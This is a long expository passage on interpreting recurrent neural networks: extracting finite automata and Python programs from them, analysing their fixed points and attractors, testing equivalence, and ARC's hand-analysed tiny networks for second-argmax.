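| A | outside | B | A |
| B | inside | A | B |

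To extract this table, a program runs text through the network and groups the hidden states into clusters. It then records which cluster follows which on each kind of character. The hand-built quotation cell's output is always close to −0.76 or 0.76, so two clusters recover the table. With three clusters, the program might split "inside" in two, because the cell's value leaks slightly during a long quotation. The split would do no harm, because a standard procedure called minimisation merges states that give the same outputs whatever characters follow.

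Ordinary text with balanced marks is enough to fill in the table, but the table also predicts how the cell will respond to a stray mark. The table shows that the cell tracks whether the number of marks is odd.

### Kolen's objection

Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from small recurrent networks in the early 1990s. A 1996 method by Christian Omlin and Giles divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, and each combination of intervals formed a region. Starting from the network's initial state, the method explored one input at a time and treated each new region it reached as a state of the automaton. It used a single hidden state from each region to determine the transitions for the whole region.

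John Kolen objected in 1993 that a machine extracted from a network can be an artefact of the clustering. Suppose, for example, that an opening quotation mark sets a cell to 1 and each ordinary character multiplies its value by 0.99. A researcher labels all values above 0.5 "inside". If the extraction program samples the value 1 from this region, the next value is 0.99, so the extracted machine stays inside until the closing mark, however long the quotation. If it samples 0.503, the next value is 0.498, so the machine leaves after one character. The cell itself crosses the boundary after 69 characters, so neither machine describes it correctly.

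The objection is weaker when the hidden states form tight, well-separated clusters, because any sensible boundary between clusters then gives the same automaton. Not every network forms such clusters, so researchers have to check.

### Extraction by asking questions

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) avoided choosing the regions in advance by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query returns the output for one string, which can be read directly from the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it fails.

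For a network that tracks quotations, L* might first test the empty string ("outside") and a single quotation mark ("inside"). The different answers show that the automaton needs two states. L* then tests a mark followed by a letter, which gives "inside", and two marks, which give "outside". Two states account for all four answers, so L* proposes the two-state table. Because L* generates its own strings, it routinely tests unbalanced marks, which a person reading pages of a novel might never see.

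Nobody can check every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the equivalence query. They roughly divided the hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and built a second automaton from this division. When the second automaton and the one from L* disagreed on a string, they ran the string through the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample that L* used to revise it. If the automaton from the division was wrong, they split a region.

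This answers part of Kolen's objection, because every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's outputs. But the two automata can agree and still differ from the network.

The method recovered all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small two-symbol test languages, in under two seconds each. For networks trained on random ten-state automata with three symbols, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

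Weiss and colleagues also tried Omlin and Giles's method on these networks, with two intervals per unit. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states. The partial machines could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, though they were often over 99% accurate on the strings they could process. Even the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ regions, so each hidden state the program visited may have had its own region, in which case high accuracy would show only that the program had memorised those states.

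Extraction can also reveal errors that ordinary tests miss. One LSTM correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but the extraction method's search soon found that it accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. However, the method failed to extract a useful automaton from this network. One automaton it proposed had 134 states and was little better than random on the training data. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network learned.

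Balanced brackets are harder in principle, because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds the search had reached a depth of eight, compared with two or three when random strings supplied the counterexamples. Although the network had classified about 44,600 training strings perfectly, one counterexample was an unbalanced string that it wrongly accepted.

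### Extraction by merging states

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with too many states and merge them. Their program first builds a tree with a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings. For the hand-built cell and the string *a"b"*, the tree has five states.

| Text so far | (none) | a | a" | a"b | a"b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
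| Output | outside | outside | inside | inside | outside |
| Hidden state | −0.76 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | −0.76 |

The program merges two states if they have the same output and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance. This reduces the five states to two. If all letters count as one symbol, this single string supplies all four transitions in the quotation table.

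Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on simple tanh networks with 100 units. With 300 sample strings, it found the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it averaged 99.6% accuracy and was exactly right in three of five runs. K-means clustering, a common method that groups points around a chosen number of centres, also succeeded on the first six but was only 57% accurate on the seventh.

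The choice of tolerance κ can change the extracted automaton, as Kolen's objection would suggest. For the language of repeated *ab*, a tolerance of 0.5 merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A tolerance of 0.01 gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. A strict tolerance is therefore safer, because minimisation can remove redundant states but cannot separate wrongly merged ones.

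Merrill and Tsilivis extracted automata from a network after 2 and 20 passes through its training data. The network was perfectly accurate both times, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the right automaton after 20 passes. One possible reason is saturation, in which growing weights push each tanh unit's output towards −1 or 1. A fully saturated network has only finitely many hidden states, so it is an automaton. However, LSTMs can also count, which requires infinitely many states, so Merrill and Tsilivis warn that an automaton extracted from an LSTM may only approximate it.

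### How a network comes to behave like an automaton

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted automata throughout training to see how the states form. Their task, streaming parity, is to determine whether the number of ones so far is odd, as the hand-built cell does for quotation marks. They trained a 100-unit recurrent network on every sequence of up to ten symbols, and it learned to answer correctly on sequences of up to 10,000.

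The network first fitted the training data with a tree that gave each sequence its own hidden state. A complete tree for this data has 2,047 states. Hidden states then began to merge. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and accuracy rose for all sequence lengths at the same time.

Nothing in the training objective asks for mergers, so van Rossem and Saxe looked for the cause in gradient descent. Suppose two sequences need the same outputs from now on, and the network is right about one but wrong about the other. Because the output changes smoothly with the hidden state, moving the second sequence's state towards the first's also moves its output towards the right answer. Their simplified model predicts that such a pair will merge roughly when

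C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here m is the length of the shorter sequence, n is the length of the shortest continuation in the training data, N is the number of continuations, and C is an unknown constant. At each step, the untrained network multiplies the distance between hidden states by G, which is below 1. If G is 0.25, the right-hand side for this training set is about 8,200 for two-symbol sequences and 459,000 for eight-symbol ones, so states for longer sequences should merge more easily.

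The experiments fitted this account. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same outputs after every continuation. With too little data or large initial weights, the network kept its tree and scored at chance on sequences of 100 symbols. With more data and smaller weights, accuracy jumped to 100%. The final automaton still had far more than two states because many states for short sequences had not merged. Minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

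These results are a stronger reply to Kolen than a good clustering score. The extraction still used a small tolerance to decide which states were the same, but if the merged states had differed in ways that mattered, errors should have shown up over thousands of steps. The model leaves out noise and regularisation, and van Rossem and Saxe say an automaton may not fully describe networks with more complex or continuous data.

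### From hidden states to Python

A large automaton may follow a simple rule that is hard to see in its transition table. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such rules as Python programs. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), runs without anyone inspecting the network.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that can learn the task. Inside it, one small feed-forward network updates the hidden state and another produces the output. The search covers the size of the hidden state and the width and depth of both feed-forward networks, which gives about 75 million combinations. MIPS tries larger and larger designs until one gets every example right in a test batch of 65,536, then works back towards the smallest that succeeds.

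Even a tiny network can have untidy weights, because different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling every hidden value and halving the weights applied to it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a standard form with many zeros and ones, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The effect is clearest in the programs for adding the last five numbers. The programs with and without this tidying are both correct, but only the tidied one makes the method obvious. The untidied program has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and updates such as −b + c + 190. If the first input is 7, variable d becomes 476 and the program outputs 483 − 476 = 7. The tidied program keeps the last five numbers in five variables, moves each along one place at every step, and adds them up.

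MIPS then tries to read the hidden states as whole numbers or bits. For example, if a network with one hidden unit produces the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS can read them as 1, 2, 4 and 5 because the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. With more units, it looks for a regular grid of points. To read the states as b bits, it looks for 2ᵇ clusters, tries every way of assigning bit patterns to them, and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this step can't handle many more bits without a better search.

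Finally, MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce the table of transitions. It fits linear formulas directly and searches by brute force for other formulas of up to six symbols. It then inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

### The rediscovered adder

In a network trained to add two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS read these as two bits, one for the output and one for the carry. If s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, the program it wrote uses these rules:

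output = carry XOR s XOR t

new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, and 0 otherwise

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program reads their digits from right to left.

| Carry before | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from bottom to top, is 100, which is binary for 4. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder. As an automaton, it has four states and four possible pairs of input digits, so the two rules replace a table of 16 entries.

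The four clusters formed a parallelogram, with one direction for each bit. More generally, Michaud and colleagues found that networks tended to store several whole numbers along directions that were not at right angles. Someone examining one unit at a time could therefore see the output and carry bits mixed together, even though the algorithm keeps them separate.

### What MIPS solved and missed

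MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, so together they solved 43. The comparison was not direct, because GPT-4 Turbo saw only two lists of ten numbers and had three attempts, while MIPS started with networks trained on large amounts of data. Michaud and colleagues meant only to show that the methods could complement each other.

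The total of 32 also depends on the choice of tasks. Eleven of the solved tasks belong to two families, adding the last few numbers and recalling a number from a few steps earlier. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. The benchmark also left out any task that the networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate does not cover them.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons why MIPS failed. In some networks, noise or non-linearity put the wrong whole number in a few entries of the table. This happened when the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from the absolute value of the current one. A person could recognise the rule from the table despite the errors, but MIPS needed a formula that matched exactly.

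Other networks, whose task was to find the most common number so far, stored information as continuous values instead of separate states. Rounding these values to whole numbers loses information that the network uses. Some recurrent networks can hold such values along a continuous attractor, a line or surface of stable states.

MIPS solved the parity task, which needs the same two states as the quotation table, but failed on balanced parentheses. The paper doesn't explain why. A short program can solve that task by counting open brackets and noting whether the count ever falls below zero. So a network can learn a simple rule perfectly and still store it in a form that MIPS cannot decode.

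### Replacing the encoder with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replace part of an existing network with an equation. Their method, DISCOVER, dates from 2019, when they used it on recurrent networks. In their main example, a GRU encoder reads a list of letters such as Q M Z and compresses it into one vector, E. A GRU decoder then uses E to write the list backwards. DISCOVER approximates the vector as

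E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + v

Each f is a vector for a letter, and each r is a vector for that letter's role, such as "first" or "last". Here ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a rank-1 matrix like a single write to Gated DeltaNet's memory. W and v turn the sum of these matrices into a vector of the right size. Training chooses all of these values to make the equation's result as close as possible to E.

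McCoy and colleagues then gave the decoder the equation's vector instead of the encoder's, and counted how often it still wrote the whole list correctly. When each role combined a letter's positions from the left and from the right, the decoder was correct on at least 99.98% of lists in each of the ten networks they trained. Positions from the right alone did nearly as well, but positions from the left alone did poorly. This makes sense for reversing a list, where the last letter comes out first.

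A good fit is informative because the equation is restrictive. If roles count from the left, for example, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. Extra parameters do not explain the good fit either. Roles based on neighbouring letters performed worse than the combined positions, even though they gave the equation 729 role vectors to adjust instead of 21. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, an equation that ignored position also worked well.

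McCoy and colleagues have since applied DISCOVER to seven large language models, all transformers. They could edit a model's vectors to make it behave as if *clever* described the lawyer in a sentence instead of the doctor.

However, as McCoy and colleagues note, DISCOVER describes the vector that the encoder produces but not how the encoder produces it. The decoder remains a neural network, so a reader still doesn't know how it turns the vector into a reversed list. A person also has to propose the roles in this version.

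A good fit also doesn't show that the network stores everything in the equation. If a network recorded only positions from the left, an equation with positions from both ends could still fit perfectly. The onion representations in small GRUs also fit this form, with each role reduced to a single number such as 1 or 0.1. So DISCOVER could succeed without showing whether a network separates positions by direction or by magnitude.

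### Testing equivalence

Most of these studies compare the replacement with the network on a sample of inputs, which can easily miss rare differences. If the two disagree on one string in a thousand, a test on 1,000 random strings has a 37% chance of finding no disagreement. An active search for counterexamples does better, as it did with the email network, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the replacement and the network always agree.

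For some small tasks, the program can be compared with the network on every possible input. The adder reads two ten-digit binary numbers, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs, only 16 times as many as in the test batch. Testing them all would show whether the program and the network are equivalent at that length.

Michaud and colleagues instead proved that the program is correct by translating it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), the journal version of their paper, describes the result as covering any binary numbers, although the appendix describes a proof for ten digits. Either way, the proof applies to the network only if the network is equivalent to the program.

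*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts finite-state machines from trained recurrent networks and proves results about the machines, but needs extra conditions to apply the proofs to the networks. It also points out that any recurrent network running at fixed precision is already a finite-state machine. An exact automaton therefore exists for any such network, but it may have an enormous number of states, so the aim is to find a compact one.

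Even an automaton that matched the network's behaviour perfectly would not show how the network works inside. One network could track quotations in a single cell and another could spread the same information over 100 units, and both would reduce to the same two-state table. L* gives the smallest automaton with the right behaviour, so it discards any redundancy in the network. Merging hidden states keeps more of the link to the network's internals, because each state of the automaton corresponds to known hidden states.

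### Larger networks and longer programs

Most successful extractions use a handful of symbols and a few states. An automaton for a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary would need 50,000 transitions from every state, so even 1,000 states would require a table of 50 million entries. Some researchers fit probabilistic machines instead, such as the hidden Markov model that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted to an LSTM's states, but these also become harder to read as they grow.

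Recent work tries to extend extraction to more varied inputs. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) adapts state merging to very large or infinite sets of inputs, such as vectors of numbers. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that see only part of their situation. It trains a second network to map the agent's hidden states to a fixed number of memory states, then reads off the transitions. This often worked better than a standard automaton-learning algorithm, but it isn't guaranteed to converge. The user chooses the number of memory states, so Kolen's objection applies here too.

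No published study appears to have extracted an automaton or program from Mamba or another state-space language model. The restriction that Grazzi and colleagues found would limit what such an extraction could recover. If a model's layers cannot track whether a count is odd or even at arbitrary length, the two-state quotation table could match the model only up to some length. The MIPS programs that recall recent numbers would also not transfer directly, because they move values from one variable to the next, whereas state-space models usually use a real diagonal update, which keeps each value in its own place.

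A longer replacement may also be too complex to understand. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, argue that an automaton can be too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so they explain single decisions instead. They find the smallest sets of input characters that account for a result, and the smallest changes that would alter it. Defenders of extraction can reply that an unreadable program is still useful if software can check it. This is a good reason to extract programs for verification, but it gives up the aim of a description people can understand.

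An explanation of a single decision is not always shorter than the automaton. Suppose an explanation must fix enough characters that no change to the others could alter the result. With straight quotation marks, changing any character to or from a mark flips the answer, so explaining why the end of a 200-character text is inside a quotation takes all 200 characters, even though the automaton has only two states. With curly marks, the explanation needs only the last opening mark and the characters after it.

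## Fixed points and attractors in the hidden state

An automaton shows which state follows which, but not what keeps a network in a state as it reads more text. To explain that, researchers treat a recurrent network as a dynamical system, in which an update rule F moves the hidden state h through a space. If the input stays constant, F depends only on h, and what the network remembers depends on where repeated updates move h.

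A fixed point is a state h* that the update F leaves unchanged, so F(h*) = h*. It is stable, and is called an attractor, if nearby states move towards it, and unstable if some move away.

### A one-bit memory

A network with one unit and the update h′ = tanh(2h) has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. A state that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95 on its way to 0.96, and one that starts at −0.3 follows the same path with the signs reversed. The unit therefore stores one bit, its sign, which could record whether the text is inside a quotation.

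Suppose an opening curly quotation mark adds 4 inside the tanh. A unit at −0.96 moves straight to 0.97 and then settles at 0.96. If some other character adds 1, the unit moves only to −0.72 and then returns to −0.96. Adding anything less than 1.92 leaves the unit below 0, so small disturbances don't erase the memory.

To find fixed points in larger networks, a program minimises

q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|²

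which is zero only at a fixed point. The program starts from many different states and adjusts each one to lower q. Simply running the network would find only stable points. From 0.3, for example, running the network leads to 0.96, but lowering q leads to 0, the unstable point that separates the two memories.

Near a fixed point, the update is approximately linear:

hₜ − h* ≈ J(hₜ₋₁ − h*)

Each entry of the Jacobian matrix J is the rate at which one coordinate of the new state changes with one coordinate of the old state. Along each eigenvector of J, one step multiplies a small distance from h* by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. In the one-unit network, λ is 0.17 at the stable points ±0.96 and 2 at the unstable point 0, so a small error shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step near a stable point and doubles near the unstable one.

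| Size of λ | Share of a small deviation left after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.01 | 270% |

A network can store a continuous quantity, such as a running total, along a direction whose eigenvalue is close to 1. It can store a bit in two separate stable points whose eigenvalues are all well below 1.

The hand-built quotation cell leaks slowly, so its only true fixed point on ordinary characters is 0. At a value of 1, however, it changes so little that q is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Researchers therefore also look for "slow points", where q is small but not zero, and have to choose a threshold for q.

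### The first trained networks

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced this method for trained networks. The hidden states of its networks changed continuously, so an eigenvalue near 0 played the role that an eigenvalue near 1 plays here. One network of 1,000 units received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three inputs and had to keep reporting the last pulse on each. It therefore needed eight memories, one for each combination of last pulses.

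The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles, which attract the state along every direction except one. To check whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse that should change one memory into another. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until one pushed it past the saddle and it settled at the new memory. The last two points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

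A second network, with 100 units, received pulses of any value and output the average of the last two. It stored the two pulse values on a plane of slow points, where the state hardly changed along two directions. Only two points on the plane were exact fixed points, so a search for those alone would have missed nearly all of it.

### Sentiment along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to text. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and one other gated design to classify reviews from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative.

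In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden state. The researchers found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, which lay along a curve close to a straight line. This is called a line attractor, because the state moves quickly onto the line but hardly moves along it unless an input word shifts it. The line also pointed in nearly the same direction as the output weights, so moving along it changes the network's prediction.

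A deviation along the line, the slowest direction, took about 1,000 words to decay to 37% of its initial size, compared with about 100 words for the next two slowest directions. At those rates, the first word of an average Yelp review (about 175 words) still has 84% of its effect along the line at the end of the review, and 17% in the other two directions.

To see what the network adds up, the researchers measured how far each word pushes the state. If v is the immediate change that a word causes, its effect k words later in the slowest direction is

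λᵏ(ℓ · v)r

where r is the direction in which the network keeps the change, and ℓ determines how much of v it keeps. The number ℓ · v had opposite signs for positive and negative words and was close to zero for neutral ones. The direction r ran along the line. The network was therefore mostly counting positive and negative words.

The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, so the line attractor explains the main operation at each step. But these errors built up over a whole review, and a classifier that used only the approximation was much less accurate than the LSTM.

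A comparison with a classifier that ignores word order supports the counting account. On IMDB, this classifier was 88.5% accurate and beat all four types of recurrent network. On Yelp, the best recurrent network reached 95.8% against the classifier's 93.4%, so it must have learned something more than counting, perhaps how to handle phrases such as *not bad*. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined such phrases in a GRU trained on artificial reviews, where *not* affected the next four words and *extremely* only the next one. The GRU still had a line attractor, and the effects of these two words corresponded to directions in the hidden state along which activity decayed faster.

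The line attractor and the sentiment unit both represent sentiment as a single number, but the unit belongs to a model trained to predict text, while the line combines many units in networks trained on sentiment labels, where a good internal score is less surprising. The fixed-point analysis also explains how the number accumulates and why it lasts, which the probe that found the sentiment unit did not. The two kinds of network may accumulate it differently, since the sentiment unit's model seemed to follow recent text, while a line attractor with a memory of 1,000 words gives early and late words similar weight.

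### Imitating a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few states and produces outputs with probabilities that depend on its current state. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) trained recurrent networks to produce sequences like those of a hidden Markov model, using random numbers as the only input. The simplest model they were trained to imitate had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state nearly always produced the first of three symbols, and the other nearly always produced the third.

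Without input, the trained networks had a single fixed point, rather than one stable point for each state as in the three-pulse task. Random input pushed the hidden state away from this point and kept it moving around a closed loop. In the two-state network, the loop had two slow regions, one for each main output, and the hidden state moved quickly between them.

Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to particular units in a 150-unit network. Two groups of three "kick neurons" started the crossings, one group for each direction. The neurons in each group excited one another and inhibited the other group. Two larger populations accumulated the random input, and each excited one group of kick neurons and inhibited the other. When enough input had accumulated, the kick neurons became active and pushed the state out of its slow region.

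They tested this account by altering the units and their input. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the random input that reached them through the larger populations, trapped the state in one slow region. Doubling either made the state overshoot the other region. The same changes to units outside these populations left the switching intact. These tests connect a description of the whole state to a few identifiable units.

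It is less certain that the network matches the target in how long it stays in each state. A two-state model with a 5% chance of switching at each step stays in a state for 20 steps on average, but the stays vary widely, and one step is the most common length. The researchers describe the network's switching as nearly periodic. Three of their four measures of fit depend only on how often each output occurs and which output follows it, so a network that switched regularly every 20 steps could do well on them. Comparing the lengths of the stays would be a more direct test.

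### What the search automates

Software for finding fixed points has been available since at least 2018, and *JEDI* (2026) used a modified version of one such toolkit. *JEDI* set the cut-off for squared speed at 10⁻¹⁵ on one task and 10⁻⁹ on another, so researchers still have to choose how slow a point must be to count.

Programs can find the fixed points of ReLU networks exactly. Once we know which units are above zero, the update is linear, and solving for a fixed point takes one matrix calculation. The solution is a fixed point of the network only if it has the same units above zero. With 50 units there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to try, but an algorithm called SCYFI avoids checking them all. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) uses SCYFI to find saddles, then traces the boundaries between the regions that lead to different attractors.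 In the one-unit memory, this boundary is the single point 0. In a larger network, it would show which disturbances can change what the network remembers.

Programs can also classify fixed points. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) labels a point as neutrally stable if the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue is within 0.001 of 1, and searches separately for limit cycles, which are closed loops that the state keeps repeating.

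None of these programs determines what a point represents. Interpreting the points was easy in the three-pulse task, because the network's output at each stable point gives the three stored values. For the sentiment networks, a person had to guess that the line stored accumulated evidence and then choose positive, negative and neutral words to test the guess. A stable point in a language model would be harder to interpret, because the model's output is only a set of probabilities for the next character or word.

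### Differences between training runs

An explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, including the three-pulse task, varying the architecture, size and starting weights. For the three-pulse task, a program turned each network's fixed points into a graph by starting the network near each point 100 times and recording where it went.

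The shapes that the hidden states traced differed between architectures, but the graphs were very similar. However, the comparison needed graphs of the same size, so the researchers discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the networks most likely to have found a different solution.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how 3,400 networks differed, using 50 random starts for each version of four tasks. Harder versions of a task made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights more different. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights, provided the researchers controlled for how much training changed the networks' internal features. So on hard tasks, a claim about fixed points may hold for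 another network even when a claim about particular connections does not.

Small changes to a task can also alter the mechanism. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes networks that had to respond after a delay. Some stored the memory in slow points and others in a limit cycle, depending on the learning rate and on task details such as whether the trial continued after the response.

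Even when every trained network reaches the same solution, the task may not require it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network normally, then trained a second network with a penalty for activity that could predict the first network's. The second network still solved the three-pulse task but did not store the memories at stable points. Its activity kept changing while its output stayed constant. Fixed points are therefore common partly because ordinary training favours them.

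*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studied linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Penalising large weights produced a single direction along which activity lasted a long time, much like a line attractor. Penalising activity produced a chain of directions, with the signal growing as it passed from one to the next. A stable linear network has only one fixed point, at zero, so finding it does not show how the network stores the number. The directions with the most activity also differed from those with the most influence on the output. Most fixed-point studies plot the state along its most active directions, and in such a network these plots could hide the mechanism.

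### Changing inputs and harder tasks

A fixed point is calculated for a constant input, but the input keeps changing when a network processes text, so the fixed point may describe a situation that never occurs. This is less of a problem for the three-pulse network because its inputs are zero most of the time. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero for their sentiment networks, which amounts to a word with no meaning. Using the average of all word vectors instead gave the same results, but that average was almost exactly zero, so this was a weak test of whether the choice of input matters.

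Characters have no neutral value, so for the *War and Peace* networks a researcher would have to repeat the search for each of the 87 characters and work out how the results fit together. If we held the input of the hand-built cell at a quotation mark, the cell would switch on and off at every step, and the search would not reveal a memory. The Markov study shows the same problem in a trained network, whose one fixed point without input did not reveal the two slow regions.

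One way around this is to recompute the fixed point at every step. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) did this for a recurrent image classifier whose input to the update changes as it processes a picture. The fixed point moved at each step, and the state followed one step behind. The eigenvalues were small (the largest had a median size of 0.15), so the state was always close to where the fixed point had just been. But untrained versions of the network also had stable fixed points, so the attraction came from the architecture, and training could add only the path that the points followed.

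Sussillo and Barak called their tasks "intentionally simple" and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. Classifying reviews is a more realistic task, but the answer is still a single number. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes work on classifying texts into N categories, where the attractor has N − 1 dimensions (for three categories, it is a triangle). A language model that predicts the next word has to keep track of many more things, and its attractors would be much harder to plot or name.

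If the same token repeats forever, each update in the state-space model Mamba multiplies each stored number by a constant a, which is below 1, and adds a constant b. The number approaches b/(1 − a) from any starting value. Each layer's output settles in turn, so a stack of these layers has only one fixed point for each token. The stack cannot store a bit in two stable points, as the one-unit network does, and has to rely on slow decay. Searching for fixed points is unnecessary because each layer's eigenvalues are its values of a.

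Mamba can still show richer dynamics when its input changes. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) shows limit cycles in agents trained to play eight video games, including agents built on simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba. In the same game, the cycles had similar shapes across architectures. Mamba's layers could not sustain such a cycle on a constant input, so its cycles must depend on the changing game images, which the agent's actions help determine. Explaining them requires analyzing the network and the game together.

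## Explaining small recurrent networks in full by hand

By reading a recurrent network's weights as well as its activations, a person can try to work out every step from input to output. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, tried this on tiny networks and succeeded at 10 parameters but not at 432. Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of how their 1.29-million-parameter Sokoban network plans its moves, but did not try to explain everything it does.

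### Finding the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton announced in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC trained them on four kinds of algorithmic task and has spent the most time on "second argmax", where the network gives the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.5, 1.2, 2.0, 0.3, the answer is the second position.

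The recurrent networks for this task read one number xₜ at a time and update their state by

hₜ = ReLU(Whₜ₋₁ + uxₜ)

After the last number, the networks multiply the state by a matrix V to get one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d hidden units and lists of n numbers, W has d² parameters, u has d and V has nd. ARC measured accuracy on lists of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. ARC also used what it learned from each network to build a better one by hand.

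| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

ARC's standard for an explanation is a "mechanistic estimate", meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights instead of measured on examples. Bad estimates are easy to produce, since someone who knows only that a list has ten positions could estimate an accuracy of 10%. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

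One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications. Testing it on 1,000 lists takes about 2.9 million and estimates its accuracy with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate with the same budget should do at least as well. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the error over many altered networks. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conjecture behind this test, that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if it has suitable advice about the network's structure.

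The other measure, "surprise accounting", counts the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. Checking a fact that could equally well have been false adds one bit to the total. ARC calls an understanding full if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select the model. Roughly, a model has 40 bits of optimisation if only one in 2⁴⁰ random choices of weights would do as well.

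### Ten parameters

ARC's hand-built network for two numbers shows how the task can work. Its first unit adds each new number and its second unit subtracts it. After the first number, the units hold ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₁), whose difference is always x₁. The recurrent weights use this difference to produce

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Only one of these is above zero, and it shows which number is smaller. In a list of two, the smaller number is the second-largest.

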